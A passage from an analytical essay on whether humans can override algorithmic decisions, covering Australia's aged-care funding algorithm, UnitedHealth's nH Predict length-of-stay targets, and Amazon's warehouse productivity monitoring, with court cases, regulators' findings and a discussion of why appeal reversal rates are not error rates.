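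Officials expected to be asked how they knew the algorithm would get the right answer without clinical judgement to correct it. They prepared to reply that it drew on more than 22,000 assessments. Those assessments came from a three-month trial in 2023, and the department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to check whether the data were good enough. Taylor Fry's report, which is among the released documents, is much less reassuring than the officials' reply.

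Taylor Fry reviewed the data, not the model. It mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside existing funding assessments without directly determining funding. The consultants called the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision "an important consideration in our review." Their scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that human. They also found that assessors rarely used the tests of memory and thinking during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

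Nobody seems to have filled this gap before the launch. At a hearing in June 2026, Senator David Pocock pointed out that the department had never given a set of results to independent clinicians to check, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Such a test would not be difficult. Several clinicians could assess the same people without seeing the tool's result, and researchers could compare their levels with the algorithm's and with each other's. The department's case for consistency would look much stronger if the clinicians disagreed with each other as often as with the tool, and much weaker if they agreed with each other but not with the tool.

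The department also argues that assessors still exercise judgement because they decide what to enter. They do, and an experienced assessor will get better answers than a careless one. But officials have used this argument to attribute wrong results to assessors, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* describes. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the department had "missed the point." An assessor who enters everything correctly can still get a bad result and can do nothing about it.

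### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the tool in April 2026. The investigation at first covered complaints about the system but not the algorithm itself. MND Australia, a motor neurone disease charity, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that this scope could miss the central problem.

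The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how the system turned answers into funding levels.

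The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. In the first, the commission called for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. In the second, it called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

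Officials had discussed the first of these recommendations before the launch. In an email of 19 October 2025, one wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model." The official also noted that the published rules covered the algorithm's first two steps but not the equations for the third. A year later, the Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box." Both descriptions are fair, because the department could see how the algorithm worked but an assessor or a client could not.

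The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but did not yet know whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. The department also cited its 2023 trial and the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the department had run its trials and consultations on older versions of the tool, before the current law took effect.

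The Ombudsman did not check whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so MND Australia's worry was partly justified. The findings are strong evidence that the department gave people too little information and too few ways to correct a mistake, but they don't show whether the algorithm makes many mistakes.

### Attempts to restore human judgement

The first change, a modest one, lets delegates send an assessment back and ask the assessor to review the answers, but only once per assessment. HelloCare criticised this as an administrative fix that left the algorithm to determine the outcome.

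Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, wanted to put the override into law. Her bill passed the Senate in mid-2026, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. It must also pass the House of Representatives, where the petition's author accuses the government of blocking it.

On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae promised instead that a delegate who disagreed with a result could refer the case to the System Governor, who could exercise discretion. The System Governor is the head of the department that defends the algorithm, so delegates could object to a result but not change it themselves. Allegheny County's screeners, by comparison, need only a supervisor's approval to override their algorithm. The government now expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

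The Ombudsman went further and recommended that delegates themselves be able to substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower plan.

A month later, a Senate committee sided with the Ombudsman and recommended in its interim report that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil adds that the committee blamed flawed scoring for delays that push people into hospital or residential care too early. The scoring is probably only one cause, since the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, rising prices and the fees that older people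 pay towards their care. The committee can't compel the government to act, so as of early December 2026 neither assessors nor delegates can change a person's level of ongoing home support.

Yesil also points out that an override would not fix the formula. If the tool underestimates the needs of people with a particular disease, each of them would still need an assessor willing to override it. The government has announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027. It had earlier set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

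### Changing the answers

Assessors who can't override an algorithm's result can still alter the information they enter, as American foster care workers and a Virginia pretrial officer did. Australian assessors have a similar motive. They also have considerable discretion, because they must decide, for example, whether a woman who can shower on a good day counts as able to shower.

Returning an assessment is a legitimate way to do this. The department's guide lists several reasons for sending one back, such as missing evidence or a spelling error, and one of them is that "the care level is not appropriate or sufficient." The delegate can write up to 2,500 characters about each part that needs another look. The assessor then revises the answers, and the algorithm runs again.

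A delegate who does this reasons backwards, from a level that seems too low to the answers that produced it. This can be a good way to find mistakes, because a low level for a very frail man may well mean that somebody entered something wrong. But if every answer is right and the formula is at fault, the delegate can only get him a better result by entering something less accurate.

The department would have trouble detecting assessors who exaggerate answers. It monitors the override button, but an exaggerated answer produces an ordinary result that the delegate can approve. Keeping the third step secret may have discouraged exaggeration, since assessors could not easily tell which answers would raise the level. Publishing the full formula would make it easier to manipulate, but it would also let clients and experts find errors. Allowing honest overrides would reduce the temptation to exaggerate.

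### The algorithm in Arkansas

Arkansas made a similar change a decade earlier. Until 2016, nurses visited people in the state's home care program and used their own judgement to set each person's hours of care. Nurses then continued to visit, but an algorithm set the hours by sorting people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. State officials defended the change much as Australia's department did, arguing that nurses' decisions were too subjective.

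Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the algorithm had not properly handled cerebral palsy, which Tammy Dobbs has. The error, which came to light during the litigation over the cuts, affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. An assessor who could see that Dobbs was no better had good reason to think that something had gone wrong, but could not have found a fault in the code by visiting her at home.

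In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order that stopped Arkansas from using the algorithm on the residents who had sued. They won because the state had not given the public proper notice that it was replacing nurses' discretion with an algorithm, not because they had proved the algorithm inaccurate. A lower court struck down the rule the following year. The state case therefore did not settle whether someone who assesses a person at home must have the power to overrule the algorithm.

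For Australia, the coding error is probably the more useful precedent. Outsiders found the error in the Arkansas system because a lawsuit forced the state to explain its calculations, and by then the system had been cutting people's hours for some time. The Ombudsman's investigation did not examine Australia's results in that way. If the information published in October 2026 is detailed enough, outside experts could now do so without going to court.

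### Taking sides without the power to disagree

If assessors and delegates in Australia follow the department's instructions, their decisions on ongoing home care levels match the tool's results 100% of the time. This agreement rate measures only compliance with the rules. On a child abuse hotline, the same rate would be alarming because it would suggest that screeners had stopped thinking. Some Australian assessors probably think the tool is usually right, while others are furious, but their decisions look the same.

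Recording a level therefore does not mean that an assessor sided with the algorithm, because the government had left assessors no choice. Rae told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm did not replace assessors, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). Assessors still conducted the interviews, but the algorithm replaced their judgement about how much care a person should get. Pocock asked officials what the assessors were for if they could not override the result and the tool ignored their qualitative observations.

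Assessors still have choices before and after the algorithm runs. They can ask a proud man twice whether he manages the stairs, or accept his first answer. Once the result arrives, they can tell him that he has 28 days to challenge it and explain which answers to check, or present the level as final. A delegate who doubts the level can use the single chance to return the answers, or approve the file anyway. These choices can matter a great deal to the person being assessed, but a count of overrides would not include any of them.

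If the new route opens in January 2027, delegates will also have to decide whether to refer a case upwards. The department could then publish how often they object and how often its head agrees with them.

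## Insurers' predictions of how long a patient needs care

Unlike the Australian assessors, who cannot change their algorithm's result, staff at naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing home stays for health insurers, can depart from a computer's prediction of how long a patient needs care. By 2023, however, the company was measuring how far they did so. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, owns naviHealth and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

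Most of its patients have Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more money when a patient goes home sooner. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility after a three-day hospital stay, provided the patient needs daily nursing or rehabilitation. Nursing homes long had an incentive to keep patients longer, and some billed Medicare for care patients did not need. Many experts also think these patients often do better at home, so there is a good case for checking how long they stay.

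### From the prediction to the denial

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated naviHealth in a 2023 series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. To use the company's prediction tool, nH Predict, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnoses and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people among 6 million past patients and estimates how long the new patient will stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

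The estimate reflects how long similar people stayed, which may not be how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches algorithmic bias at Berkeley, told STAT that some patients leave because they can't pay or their insurance is poor. If the database includes people whose insurers stopped paying too early, the tool will predict short stays for later patients too.

*Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing by UnitedHealth, describes what the coordinator does next. The coordinator talks to the facility and the family and helps plan the return home, for example by ordering safety equipment. The coordinator also uses the prediction to help choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. At the review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who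 is a doctor. Only medical directors can deny care. naviHealth has 122 of them and about 2,000 coordinators.

After a denial, the patient receives a notice that coverage is ending and can appeal to an outside contractor that decides such disputes for Medicare. The patient gets a detailed explanation only after appealing. Later appeals can reach a judge.

In principle, this arrangement favours the patient, because the frontline worker can extend care without anyone else's approval, but only a doctor can refuse it. Former coordinators, however, told STAT that they had to request extensions and that most of their requests were denied.

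Even by the company's account, the prediction helps determine when someone considers whether coverage should end. One training document told coordinators to mention the likely discharge date on their first visit, so that patients would not be "surprised" by a denial, and to discuss the date again a day or two before the denial.

### Dolores Millam's broken leg

Dolores Millam fell and broke her leg in the summer of 2020. She also had heart disease, diabetes and chronic pain. After surgery, she entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August with a doctor's order to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. nH Predict estimated that she would need 15 days of care.

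A few days after the predicted date, at four o'clock on a Friday, Millam and her daughter, Holly Hennessy, learned that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had stopped paying. Millam could not get to the toilet by herself, and staff were moving her with a hoist. Hennessy made about 100 phone calls to find out why this was happening and where her mother could go.

They lost their first two appeals. The contractor, Livanta, found no medical issues that required daily skilled nursing. Millam stayed anyway and went home in late October with a bill of almost $40,000. In November a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial and that it should pay in full.

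STAT did not report what Millam's coordinator recommended or whether the medical director relied on the prediction. The evidence is clearer for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder whose insurer, Security Health Plan, used naviHealth in 2019. The tool predicted that she would need 16.6 days of care, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate to argue that Walter no longer qualified.

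UnitedHealth now says that medical directors decide without relying on nH Predict. Practice may have changed since Walter's case, which predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth in May 2020. But the case shows that a doctor's signature on a denial does not rule out the tool's influence.

### Keeping stays within 1% of the prediction

Several former employees told STAT that the tool was useful but objected to how managers used it. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth set a target in 2022 for coordinators to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, then narrowed it to less than 1% in 2023. The company calculated this across patients, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten people, they could stay for 101 days in total.

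This allowance is small. One coordinator had 27 patients. If the tool predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days and the allowance would be less than five days. A single patient who needed an extra week would exceed it, and the coordinator would have to get other patients out early to compensate.

Better predictions would not solve this, because recovery times vary. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary independently around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days (8 × √27). A coordinator who kept every patient exactly as long as necessary would miss the target nearly half the time.

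The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If a patient was predicted to need 17 days but returned to hospital after five, the stay would presumably have counted as 12 days under the prediction, which could improve the coordinator's figures.

naviHealth told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, was only one of several measures of performance and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If a coordinator missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons. Chance variation would largely cancel out across the whole company, so this defence would be reasonable if naviHealth had used the target only at that level. But STAT found it in a document listing a case manager's performance goals, and in a presentation that tracked case managers' results month by month.

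Former coordinators said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. In 2023, naviHealth fired one of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch. Lynch said she was fired for missing performance goals, including length of stay, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. A coordinator who heard about her case would have had reason to worry, though it does not prove that the company fired people for keeping patients too long, because Lynch gave other reasons too.

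Employees could override the prediction, but the target limited how often, and those who did so too often risked a worse performance review. Two equally ill patients could get different decisions because one coordinator could still approve extra days within the target and the other could not.

Medical reviewers could still overrule coordinators who argued for more time. In 2021, before the targets that STAT documented, staff in at least two states complained that reviewers were ending coverage for patients whom the staff had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told staff that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth said that it did not know of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read the whole file.

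### The rise in denials

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the denial rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The insurer's denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

These figures cover requests for advance approval, not decisions to end a stay already under way, so they cannot show how many stays nH Predict's discharge dates cut short. The staff found a 2022 naviHealth presentation that described coordinators using the tool "to determine optimal" placement while patients were still in hospital. UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm did not make admission decisions and that the presentation was mistaken if it suggested otherwise. UnitedHealth also said in a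 court filing that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of these advance reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it for some part before then.

Other changes could also explain the rise. UnitedHealthcare was testing a different automated system in 2021, and denials increased in the tests. According to minutes of a company meeting, this was because reviewers were finding evidence they had previously missed. If so, the reviews had improved. STAT also found that, until November 2023, naviHealth barred its frontline reviewers from approving rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. Those requests had to go to doctors, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. The company disputed that description but said it did not know its denial rates.

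The Senate staff did not claim to have separated these causes. They considered the figures troubling whether technology or human discretion had produced them.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), the patients' lawyers in a class action against UnitedHealth, state in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* that over 80% of denials of advance approval were reversed when patients appealed. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies that this is true of its own denials and says the allegation appears to rest on data from the whole Medicare Advantage market. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, responded to online posts claiming that the company's AI had a "90% error rate."

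Appeal results can't be used to calculate the error rate for all denials, because only a fraction of patients appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 100 patients appeal and 80 of them win. If the appeal decisions are all correct, at least 80 denials were wrong, but nobody has checked the other 900. The true error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

More generally, let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of those appeals that they win, and u the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The error rate is ar + (1 − a)u. Appeal records give a and r but no information about u.

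People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would tend to make u low, but the sickest patients may also be the least able to appeal, which would raise it. Millam had a daughter who could make 100 phone calls, but some patients have no one to do that. Jackie Martin, one of the eight patients in the lawsuit, never appealed, so his denial would not count in any reversal rate.

Appeal decisions can also be wrong, or rest on evidence that the insurer did not have. Millam's case would have counted as a correct denial after her first two appeals and as an error after the third. Independent clinicians could estimate much better how often denials are wrong by reviewing a random sample of all denials, appealed or not.

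A patient who wins an appeal may soon face another denial. According to UnitedHealth's answer to the lawsuit, Frank Perry received a notice on 10 May 2023 that his coverage was ending. He got it overturned on 13 May, received another on 15 May and lost both appeals against that one. A former coordinator told STAT that a supervisor had instructed her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. naviHealth said that repeated denials can be legitimate, for example when someone has since installed a ramp at the patient's home, and that it sometimes disagrees with Medicare's contractor.

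Fast appeals against the ending of rehabilitation services rose across Medicare Advantage from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. Coordinators at naviHealth who encouraged patients to appeal risked missing their length-of-stay target, because an appeal typically added several days to a stay. They also risked criticism for the number of appeals; Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients were appealing too often.

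### The lawsuit and the duty to assess individuals

The class action, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, began in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from it. UnitedHealth denies this and says that the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that doctors make every denial using Medicare's criteria.

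No court has decided which account is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce coordinators' performance, pay and disciplinary records going back to 2017. The court's *Order* (2026) treats those records as relevant but leaves for later whether nH Predict determines coverage. When UnitedHealth filed its latest answer in September 2026, the court had not yet certified a class, so the case formally covered only the named patients.

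The plaintiffs argue that the use of the tool caused members to overpay for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court could accept that argument without deciding how many more days of care each patient needed, so even a victory for the plaintiffs might not show how many denials were medically wrong.

The duty to assess each patient individually predates the software. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing home patients were entitled to have their need for daily physical therapy assessed individually, and that the government could not let intermediaries deny claims under unauthorised blanket rules. Since 2024, Medicare has also told private insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but cannot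 end care on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

That rule would prohibit a computer from ending Millam's coverage by itself. It does less to counter a performance target, which influences the employee before a doctor sees the file. A coordinator could refer a patient on day 17 to meet her target, a doctor could then assess the patient and deny more care, and the insurer could truthfully say that the prediction alone had not decided the case. The Senate staff recommended that Medicare expand its rules to stop predictive technology from unduly influencing human reviewers. They warned that reviewers may face pressure to "rubber-stamp" the technology's recommendations.

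## Warehouse supervisors and automated productivity targets

A naviHealth coordinator was supposed to help patients recover while meeting a target that could cut their care short. A supervisor in an Amazon warehouse, by contrast, manages the people affected by the target and has no duty to serve them. The supervisor's job is to get orders out on time, and the scans that measure each employee also count toward the output of the supervisor's area. When an employee says that pregnancy, an injury or a trip to the toilet explains a gap in the record, accepting the explanation may be against the supervisor's interests too.

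### From a scan to a warning

Amazon's warehouse employees use scanners that show them what to do next and record each item they handle. Software turns these records into a work rate, such as items per hour, and compares it with a target. It also measures the gaps between scans. Amazon has called long gaps "time off task" in its American warehouses.

When French inspectors visited two Amazon warehouses in 2019, ten minutes without a scan produced a blue bar on the supervisor's dashboard, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. The supervisor could also see the employee's latest error and call up records from the previous 31 days. Amazon told the inspectors that such gaps usually meant a technical fault, an employee who needed help with the task, or an unauthorised break. The bar looks the same in each case, so somebody has to ask the employee what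 happened. If idle time built up, or weekly performance fell by more than 10%, Amazon sent the employee an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining, and disciplinary action sometimes followed.

American employees faced stricter rules, at least on paper. Raw Story's *New documents reveal harsh scrutiny Amazon workers toil under in warehouses* (2022) describes documents that allowed a written warning for 30 minutes of time off task in a day, and dismissal for 120 minutes. Employees could also be disciplined for working too slowly. Claims Journal reports that in 2017, managers in New Jersey warned a man that he could lose his job unless he sped up. He was scanning 164 items an hour, and the target was about 175.

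The two measures can penalise the same absence twice. Suppose an employee scans 175 items an hour while working but spends half an hour of a ten-hour shift in the toilet. If the rate is calculated over the whole shift, it falls to about 166 (175 × 9.5/10), close to the rate for which the New Jersey man received a warning. A supervisor who excuses the idle time would also have to get the rate corrected.

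Amazon said write-ups like his did not reflect its current policies. In June 2021 it announced that it had begun averaging time off task over a longer period before managers spoke to anyone about it. The longer period protects an employee who has one bad afternoon, but it does much less for someone whose condition adds ten minutes off task to every shift, because their average stays just as high.

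It is unclear what thresholds Amazon's American warehouses use now. In December 2022, Amazon's European head, Brian Palmer, told the British Parliament that the company could dismiss people for missing targets, including targets for idle time, according to Lewis Silkin's *Amazon fined for excessive and illegal employee monitoring* (2024).

### The Baltimore dismissals

In 2019 The Verge obtained a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon explained how the company fired people at its Baltimore warehouse. The letter was Amazon's response to an employee's complaint about his dismissal to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces employees' right to organise. Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time employees at the warehouse for inefficiency, roughly a tenth of the workforce, according to CBS News.

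KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* describes software that generated a warning when an employee missed productivity targets or left the workstation without explanation. Managers went round every day to check employees' reasons, including toilet breaks, and could stop a warning if they were satisfied. After several warnings, the software automatically ended the person's employment. According to the letter, Amazon monitored productivity this way at all its North American fulfilment centres.

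A warning therefore stood unless a supervisor intervened. Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* reports that Amazon said supervisors could override the process, but an employee with a good excuse still needed a supervisor who believed it and was not too busy or indifferent to act.

After the story came out, Amazon said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people. It said that the lawyer had made a mistake, that it was correcting the record with the Board, and that it coached employees who fell short. Amazon had reason to describe the system differently to the Board and to reporters. In a dispute about an unfair dismissal, an automatic process makes it harder to accuse a manager of acting on a grudge, but the idea of software firing people was more likely to alarm reporters.

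The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because software can dismiss people by default while a manager keeps the power to stop it. The Board probably never examined the question. The docket that best fits the case, NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018), shows that the Board approved the withdrawal of the complaint nine days after the date of the letter.

The number of dismissals does not show how often managers accepted an excuse. Neither does a larger figure from Staten Island, New York, where Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices in a year to a workforce of about 5,300, according to Truthout's *In a Year, Amazon Disciplined Workers 13,000 Times at Now-Unionized Warehouse*. That is about 2.5 notices per employee, so managers evidently let many warnings stand. But some of those employees may have had no excuse, and the total leaves out every warning that a manager stopped. Calculating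 the share of disputes decided in the system's favor would require Amazon to release records of the explanations employees gave and what managers did about them.

### Willamina Barclay's request for a chair

Willamina Barclay collected items for customers' orders at an Amazon warehouse in Rochester, New York. After learning in March 2025 that she was pregnant, she repeatedly asked managers for a seat, extra breaks and no heavy lifting. Brown (2026), in *Your job or your baby*, draws on a lawsuit filed in September 2026 to describe a day when Barclay felt lightheaded and pleaded for a chair. A manager refused because she had no formal accommodation, and said that if he gave her a chair he would "have to give everybody else a chair."

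The manager does not seem to have doubted that she felt faint. He wanted an approval he could point to, and he worried about setting a precedent. Australia's health department defends its home care algorithm with a similar argument for treating everyone alike, although home care costs much more than a chair.

Amazon took weeks to answer Barclay's requests and asked for medical documents. It then allowed four breaks a day but no chair, and moved her to another position where she still had to lift heavy packages. According to the lawsuit, Amazon also deducted the new breaks from her unpaid time off, which employees earn at five minutes per hour worked, up to 80 hours. She went to human resources several times to get this fixed, but stopped when she found that Amazon was deducting those visits too.

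Barclay once left the warehouse in a wheelchair to go to hospital with sharp pains. Another time she went home because she could not stop vomiting, and supplied a doctor's note. Amazon deducted both absences from the bank and fired her when it was empty.

An employee who earns five minutes of leave an hour must work 120 hours, or three 40-hour weeks, to earn back the leave she loses by missing one ten-hour shift. Anyone who is ill even moderately often will run out. It is unclear how much of this counting was automated, but the lawsuit describes a process in which it was not enough for a manager to accept an employee's explanation. Amazon had approved Barclay's breaks but still recorded them as time she owed. A sympathetic supervisor would have had to find someone with the power to correct the balance.

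The suit is a proposed class action under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, a federal law that requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for pregnancy. Its claims are still allegations. Sultana Hossain, an Amazon Labor Union official, told Brown that Barclay's experience was common and that Amazon typically fires such employees for "job abandonment" once their leave runs out. Employees also said that managers asked whether they were "safe to work," and that those who said yes had to continue without any adjustment while those who said no went on unpaid leave. The union is in conflict with Amazon, and neither its account nor the lawsuit can show how many requests the company handles properly.

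### Injuries and the pace of work

A supervisor who excuses slow work may also be preventing an injury. Amazon looked into this in a 2020 internal study called Project Soteria. The study became public in December 2024 through *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*, a report by the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders.

Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) reports that Amazon's Project Soteria found a connection between the speed of work and injuries, as regulators in Washington state had. The project also examined two temporary policies from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Amazon gave employees more time off and stopped disciplining them for working too slowly. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports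 that both policies lowered the risk of injury and that the study team asked to make them permanent. Amazon's leaders refused, saying this might "negatively impact" productivity.

Pausing discipline had much the same effect as ordering every supervisor to excuse every slow shift, so the pause is unusually direct evidence of what leniency does. The pandemic changed a lot else in warehouses at the same time, which makes the effects of the pause hard to isolate. But Amazon's own staff found the results convincing enough to recommend a permanent change.

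Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024) reports that the committee's staff also found Amazon recorded 30% more injuries than the warehouse industry average in 2023. Amazon called the report's main premise "fundamentally flawed." It argued that if speed caused injuries, they would have gone up as its warehouses got faster, and they had not. Glenn Spencer of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, pointed out that Amazon's recorded injury rate fell by 30% between 2019 and 2023. The committee considered that figure misleading because the 2019 rate was higher than in either of the two years before. Spencer replied that Amazon had seen injuries rising and done something about it.

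Amazon's argument is weaker than it seems, because better equipment or training could reduce injuries across the company even if working faster remained more dangerous than working slowly in the same building. The Soteria findings are more direct evidence on whether working faster is more dangerous.

The injury rate also depends on what Amazon records. Federal rules require employers to report injuries that need more than first aid. The committee's staff said that Amazon sometimes treated people at its on-site clinics, called AmCare, when it should have referred them to outside doctors, which kept injuries out of the official count. Spencer defended the clinics and complained that the report did not make clear that its claims were unverified. If the staff are right, the practice could also hurt employees in disputes with their supervisors, because a worker whom the clinic treated and sent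 back to work has no outside doctor's note to explain why she is slow.

### Quota laws and the French fine

Several American states have tried to limit when supervisors can punish employees for missing quotas. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give employees a written description of any quota they must meet. Employers cannot punish anyone for missing an undisclosed quota, or one that leaves no time for meals, rest or the toilet. Employees can also ask for records of their own work speed. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws.

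Under these laws, an employee who missed a quota because of a toilet break no longer depends entirely on the supervisor's goodwill. The laws would probably have helped Barclay less, who lost her job over a leave balance. They also apply only if the employer has a quota. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged people over a long period against the whole site's performance.

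Amazon's defence shows why disclosure is difficult when a company compares employees with each other: the pace that keeps somebody out of trouble depends on how fast colleagues work that week, so the employee can't know it in advance. California's regulator treated the comparison as a quota, but employees still need to know what speed is enough. Fines for missing notices also provide little evidence of whether the laws have slowed the work or reduced dismissals.

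In December 2023 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million under data protection law. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three measurements that the regulator considered illegal. One recorded gaps in scanning of ten minutes or more, and another recorded gaps of between one and ten minutes. The third, which Amazon called the "stow machine gun," flagged an error if an employee shelving goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed scanners to run its warehouses, but objected that employees might have to justify every interruption, however short. It also thought 31 days was too long to keep each employee's detailed records.

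Amazon said the findings were factually wrong. It told reporters it measured idle time to find problems in the supply chain quickly, not to control people's every movement, according to SecurityWeek. It still promised to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30 and to switch off the "stow machine gun."

Amazon won most of its appeal. On 23 December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that all three measurements were lawful but that keeping the data for 31 days was not, and cut the fine to €15 million, as ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) reports. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons. The idle-time measure flagged only gaps of more than ten consecutive minutes and did not affect legally guaranteed breaks. The measure for shorter gaps applied only just before and after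 scheduled breaks. The third measure was meant to catch handling errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed.

The CNIL and the court disagreed about whether having to explain a twelve-minute gap is itself a harm. The CNIL thought it put employees under continuous pressure, while the court considered the monitoring a proportionate way to run a warehouse. The court's view is easier to accept if supervisors respond sensibly to explanations, but the court ruled on collecting and keeping data, not on which explanations a supervisor has to accept.

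### Managers who ignore the staffing software

Most of what the public knows about these disputes comes from employees, their lawyers and Amazon's spokespeople. Supervisors usually appear in these accounts only as the people who refused. Interviews with supervisors could show how often they stop warnings, which excuses they believe and whether lenient decisions count against them.

Some managers' views became public in July 2026, when Business Insider reported on internal Amazon messages and documents. These views concern software that tells managers where to put their staff, not software that tracks idle time. One such tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags employees to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). In the documents, Amazon projected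 that the tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labour a year, a figure it now calls inaccurate.

Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, writes that managers repeatedly overrode this software, looked for loopholes that let them add staff hours, and asked their superiors to switch off its controls. They complained that it did not account for urgency and took people away from areas that needed them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) that, according to Amazon's documents, some warehouses hid hours by editing time records.

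These managers seem to have been protecting their own area's output, which could fall when the software took staff away. It could also fall when an employee stopped scanning, so a manager might override the staffing tool and let an idle-time warning stand for the same reason. This is an inference from two different systems, and the managers in the messages may not be the ones who hand out warnings. Still, it explains a refusal to excuse slow work better than automation bias does.

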